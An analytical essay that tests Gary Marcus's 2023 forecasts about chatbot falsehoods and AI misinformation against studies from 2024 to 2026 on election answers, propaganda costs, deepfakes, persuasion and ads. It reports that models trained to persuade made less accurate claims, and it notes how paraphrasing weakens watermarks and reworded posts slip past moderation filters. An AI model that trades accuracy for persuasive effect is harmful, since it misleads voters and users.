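Marcus's remark about instructions is easiest to test with a question the model is allowed not to answer. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", again with the words "if you know", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. LLMs receive such a word in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, so they don't see its letters directly. DeepSeek-R1, which has had reasoning training, spelled the word out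 and correctly counted one. Step-by-step reasoning can fix a miscount, but it can't supply a birthday the model never learned, so the model can only answer honestly by declining to give a date.

The claim that ChatGPT "cannot constrain itself to only say true things" is literally true, but it is true of people too. A more useful question is how often current systems get things wrong that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, over repeated attempts and close variants of a question.

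Part of that fall is arithmetic, since a system that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than everyday ones, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once. Failures of visual perception, which have little to do with regard for truth, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Still, anyone who wants to automate a task needs it to work every time, and the weaker models were far less consistent. For one of them, the share of question families it got right at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the share it got right every time.

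Voting rules make a harder everyday test, because they differ between states and change between elections. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports how seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, answered election questions before the US midterms. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics stated a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers contained such an error, as did a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In three states the researchers also asked questions in Spanish, and 32% of the voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with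 14% of the same questions in English.

One of Marcus's statements is out of date because chatbots can now search the web. According to the episode's notes, reposted in Culturesmith's *Artificial Intelligence+anon_exchange_04*, he wrote that large language models contain "literally no mechanisms for checking the truth of what they say". In Anthropic's own tests with questions about the midterm elections, two Claude models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. A chatbot may still choose a bad source or misread a good one.

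Other error rates from 2026 vary with the questions and the grading. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found 6% of answers to general English questions about voting inaccurate, another 6% outdated and 16% incomplete or unclear. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4, a day late. Forum AI asked four chatbots about the news, and nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

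Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported in early 2024 on a similar exercise, in which a majority of testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. One answer, from Llama 2, described a nonexistent way for Californians to vote by text message. The testers used developer interfaces, which, as they acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024), don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. The tests differ too much to give a rate of improvement, but all the later figures are lower. That is hard to reconcile with Marcus's verdict in late 2024 that on factuality "we are still pretty much where we were" when ChatGPT came out. His milder statement in the same essay, that hallucinations "certainly haven't vanished", was still true when Americans voted in November 2026.

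## Whether cheap text brought a flood of misinformation

### The forecast and its price

Marcus predicted to Klein that propagandists and fraudsters would use nearly free text to produce unlimited stories that looked like ordinary news, with invented sources and data. People might catch one such story, he argued, but they couldn't monitor 10,000, and no existing technology could do it for them. Readers who saw only authoritative paragraphs that all looked like Wikipedia would then either treat everything as true by default or "flip a switch" and take none of it seriously.

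In the excerpts that Bownds published, Marcus said that Russian trolls spent about $1 million a month during the 2016 election and could now have their own version of GPT-3 for less than $500,000. The second figure was the advertised price of training such a model, so he was comparing a one-time cost with a monthly one. He also understated how cheap the text had become, because nobody has to train a model to use one. Labenz quoted OpenAI's price as $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that an LLM reads and writes. At that price, a 500-word article of about 670 tokens cost about 1.3 cents, and one month of the trolls' budget could have bought roughly 75 million articles.

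That number is so large that the trolls may never have been short of articles. Later in 2023, Marcus hosted a podcast episode, Aventine's *How AI Will Turbocharge Misinformation*, in which he said that the cost of creating misinformation had "basically gone to zero" and that a laptop could now replace a troll farm. But he also said that some of the fake accounts behind Russian disinformation in 2016 had posted and commented for at least two years to earn credibility. An LLM can write the comments, but it can't shorten the time needed to earn that credibility. His guest Rumman Chowdhury, who had led an ethics team at Twitter, thought that misinformation was largely about what people want to believe.

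One of the episode's examples supports the same conclusion. In May 2023 a single fake picture of the Pentagon on fire briefly sent the stock market down. The picture spread because verified Twitter accounts shared it.

### Was production ever the constraint?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton researcher whom Klein interviewed in 2026, made the fullest case that AI had not brought a flood of misinformation in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined every case in a WIRED database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, had openly cloned his own voice to talk to voters. For the other 39, they estimated the cost of making the same material without AI, by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor, and their estimates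 never exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cited a collection of false claims about the US election in which "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing such as slowing down a speech, were seven times as common as AI-generated content.

Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that distribution and demand limit the spread of misinformation. New falsehoods compete with old ones for the same readers and mostly reach partisans who already agree with them.

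Kapoor and Narayanan's price comparison doesn't fully answer Marcus's argument, which was about quantity. A few hundred dollars is cheap for one fake, but 10,000 fakes at $300 each would cost $3 million, compared with about $134 for 10,000 articles from GPT-3. Their point about attention does answer his argument, since readers don't have more time to read when writing gets cheaper. The database could also miss thousands of dull articles on obscure websites, because journalists collect the fakes that somebody notices. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many entries may be missing.

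Cheap text can also be easier to distribute. In Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen explained that people spreading disinformation can keep tweaking a post until some versions get past the moderators. Filters that look for copies of a known falsehood are much worse at catching reworded versions.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for the scarcity of deceptive deepfakes. Influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to flatter a candidate, because deception could bring legal trouble and damage their reputations, risks that are smaller for foreign trolls.

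### What propagandists did with it

The best test of the volume claim comes from DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia whose operators began using an LLM partway through its life. Journalists and Clemson University researchers exposed the site in December 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 23,000 of its articles from before and after the change. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that output doubled and that the articles stayed as persuasive as before.

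So Marcus was right that propagandists would adopt these tools and produce more. But doubling is far from "limitless quantity", and the operators could have afforded much more text than they published, so something other than the price of writing seems to have limited them. This is only one site, though, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that its operators would have expanded anyway, or show how many real readers changed their minds.

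An Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026 relied even less on volume. The operatives used ChatGPT to create seven imaginary reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). They wanted stories good enough for a real editor to publish, because real outlets already have readers who trust them. OpenAI can find only the operations that use its own service, and a group running its own model could behave differently.

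A flood of false articles may have an effect even if no person reads them, because AI tools can repeat their claims. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, found that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33% of the time. A person won't read thousands of nearly identical articles, but a company might collect them as training data, and a chatbot might retrieve them when it searches the web. Marcus did not describe this route to Klein, and the quantity of text could matter a great deal here. The auditors tested claims they already knew the network had spread, so the 33% isn't the share of ordinary answers that contain Russian propaganda.

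### The elections of 2024 and 2026

The Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered 2024 election results in the UK, France, the rest of Europe or the US, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections, we're still working in the dark* agreed that the worst predictions had not come true, but objected that there was too little data to declare AI harmless. The methodological point seems right to me, because researchers could fail to detect a half-point effect even if it decided a close race.

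By the 2026 US midterms, AI-generated political material was much more common. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that campaigns and outside groups spent more than 3,000 times as much promoting such ads as in the 2024 cycle, and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. An October count by the Wesleyan Media Project, cited by Xinhua, found 220 ads with total spending of $137 million, or more than $600,000 per ad. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that a few hundred dollars will usually buy a convincing fake, nearly all of this money was spent getting people to see the ads. The ads were also paid commercials from political groups, rather different from the anonymous mass of fake news that Marcus had in mind.

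James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) describes ads from a conservative nonprofit that skewed his words and positions. He won, but a win can't establish what Javaid (2026) concludes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Democrats beat their polls across the country, and a national swing like that could easily hide a few points lost to deepfakes.

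The pattern of false claims on social media fits the demand explanation better. By October 19, NewsGuard had confirmed 382 appearances of 27 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms, and X accounted for 55% of those appearances, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026). That is about 14 appearances per claim, which looks like a few stories spreading widely, although NewsGuard can count only what its staff find, and its list is not limited to claims made with AI.

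On Election Day, thousands of accounts spread reports of power outages and machine errors at polling places and speculated that they were deliberate. Open Measures' *After the Vote* found that these rumors faded after President Trump told The New York Times that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. When he later shared posts casting doubt on voting machines, they didn't catch on more widely. People can spread such rumors without an LLM, and the supply of text had not changed overnight. Trump, whom these communities listened to, had changed his message, but the timing alone can't prove that he caused the drop.

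### Can the text persuade anyone?

GPT-3, the model Marcus named, could write effective propaganda. *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* reports a preregistered survey experiment, in which the researchers fixed their analysis in advance. US respondents read articles by real foreign propagandists or GPT-3's versions, then said whether they agreed with the propaganda's main claim. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive, and when a person fluent in English edited the prompts or picked the best results, the articles could be as persuasive as the originals. But the researchers gave respondents the articles to read, so the experiment did not test whether such propaganda would find an audience.

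Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) have since tested conversation in three much larger experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. The experiments had 76,977 participants and used 19 LLMs to argue about 707 political issues. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. According to the University of Oxford's summary, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), further training for persuasion increased the models' effect by up to 51%, and particular prompts increased it by up to 27%. These gains are relative, so a 51% increase would raise a 10-point shift in opinion to about 15 points. The most persuasive arguments contained many checkable claims, and the density of these claims accounted for roughly half of the explainable variation in persuasiveness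 between models.

The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. This doesn't show that falsehoods persuade better than facts, since a model pushed to make many claims may run out of true ones. But the result is close to what Marcus feared. Training a system to influence listeners made its claims less accurate, which makes it much like Frankfurt's bullshitter, who speaks for effect and is indifferent to the truth.

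Falling costs should also matter most in conversation. A propagandist can write an article once and copy it for free, with or without AI, but has to write a new conversation for each person. An LLM can argue individually with ten million voters, which no troll farm could do.

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited people who had agreed to take part, however, while other voters would have to choose to use a chatbot. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8% of US adults told the Pew Research Center they had used one for information about the 2026 election. It also describes an analysis of chatbot records in which users asked for political facts much more often than for judgments, such as whom to vote for. A persuasive bot could also contact people on social media without being asked, and neither finding measures how often that happens.

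### Detection and trust

Labenz was optimistic about detection because a free detector seemed to work more often than not and OpenAI was working on a way to put a hidden signal, or watermark, in a model's output. When an LLM has several plausible next words, a watermarking program uses a secret key to influence the choice. Each choice looks natural, but anyone with the key can check whether the words in a long passage follow its pattern more often than they would by chance. Paraphrasing weakens the pattern, and Labenz himself doubted that watermarking would withstand attempts to evade it. The model's owner also has to add the watermark, and trolls with "their own version of GPT-3" would have no reason to do so.

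OpenAI released its own text detector weeks after the interview and withdrew it that July because it was too inaccurate. In 2026 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested whether popular chatbots could spot AI-generated images, audio and video. Most of them couldn't, even when they had made the item themselves, Ahmed reports, although they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. Chatbots aren't purpose-built detectors, so the results apply more to a voter who asks ChatGPT whether a video is real than to a specialist with good software. When the center repeated its tests of six image generators in October, only one company had made real safety improvements, according to *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026).

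The Iranian stories got past editors too. OpenAI caught that operation, but the operatives were using OpenAI's own service. Marcus's claim that nothing "really protects us" has therefore held up fairly well, especially where propagandists run their own models.

There is less evidence for his prediction about readers. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports experts' worry that voters would begin to doubt real things as well as fall for fakes. That worry repeats his prediction three and a half years later, without measuring whether it has come true. Kapoor and Narayanan are skeptical about AI misinformation in general, but they take seriously one version of this worry, the "liar's dividend", which lets a politician dismiss an embarrassing but genuine recording as AI-generated.

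A survey by a political consultants' foundation, reported by Xinhua, found people somewhere between Marcus's two extremes. Only 1% called AI their most credible source of election information, yet one in five voters planned to use it to look into a race. People apparently consult sources they don't rank first, much as they always have. The survey can't show whether they check AI's answers.

### Advertising comes to ChatGPT

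Marcus and Klein also discussed how an LLM could write answers that nudge users toward clicking on advertising links. Labenz replied that AI companies charged for access instead, which was a fair description of January 2023. But Microsoft was showing ads in its Bing chatbot by that spring, nearly three years before ChatGPT had them.

In February 2026 OpenAI began showing sponsored links at the bottom of chats for people on its free and cheapest paid plans. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, thought the ads looked "harmless enough" but compared them with the modest first ads on Google and Facebook. OpenAI promised that ads would not affect answers and that advertisers would not see anyone's chats. It also reserved the right to add new formats and ways for businesses to interact with users, which Battelle considered a very large loophole.

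OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced in August that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after they launched. That is less than a dollar a year for each of its more than one billion weekly users, and OpenAI describes advertising as one source of income alongside subscriptions and usage fees. Some agencies complained that they weren't seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

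ChatGPT uses a language model to choose ads, interpreting what a user wants over several turns of conversation (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). This system runs separately from the one that writes the answers (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*). The stated benefit is that a slow ad server can't delay a reply. OpenAI said in February that past chats could influence the choice of ad, but Pogorelec (2026, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*) describes a practice in August that relied only on the current conversation.

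The concern in the interview was that the answers themselves would sell things, and OpenAI's design keeps ads out of the answers. But the commercial motive that Labenz thought was missing now exists, and the persuasion experiments suggest that a company could train a model to sell quite effectively.

### Marcus's list of harms in 2026

In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (October 24, 2026), Marcus listed what he saw as the damage so far. The list included "wholesale disinformation," which he had forecast directly to Klein, and a rise in phishing scams, which loosely fits his warning about people who spread falsehoods to make money. His forecast may hold up best for fraud. A scammer who clones a grandson's voice needs to frighten only one listener, so the limits on distribution and demand that restrain political propaganda hardly apply.

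The rest of the list goes beyond that forecast: nonconsensual deepfake pornography, "cognitive surrender", governments' subtle influence over LLMs, surveillance, the use of artists' and writers' work without permission, job losses, and a wave of hacking that some were calling "Black October". Marcus added that employment had been affected less than some had expected, and that his friends had gotten a lot out of the technology, mainly for coding. He still thought it easy to argue that generative AI had been a net harm to society. The list omits advertising, although ChatGPT had been carrying ads for eight months.
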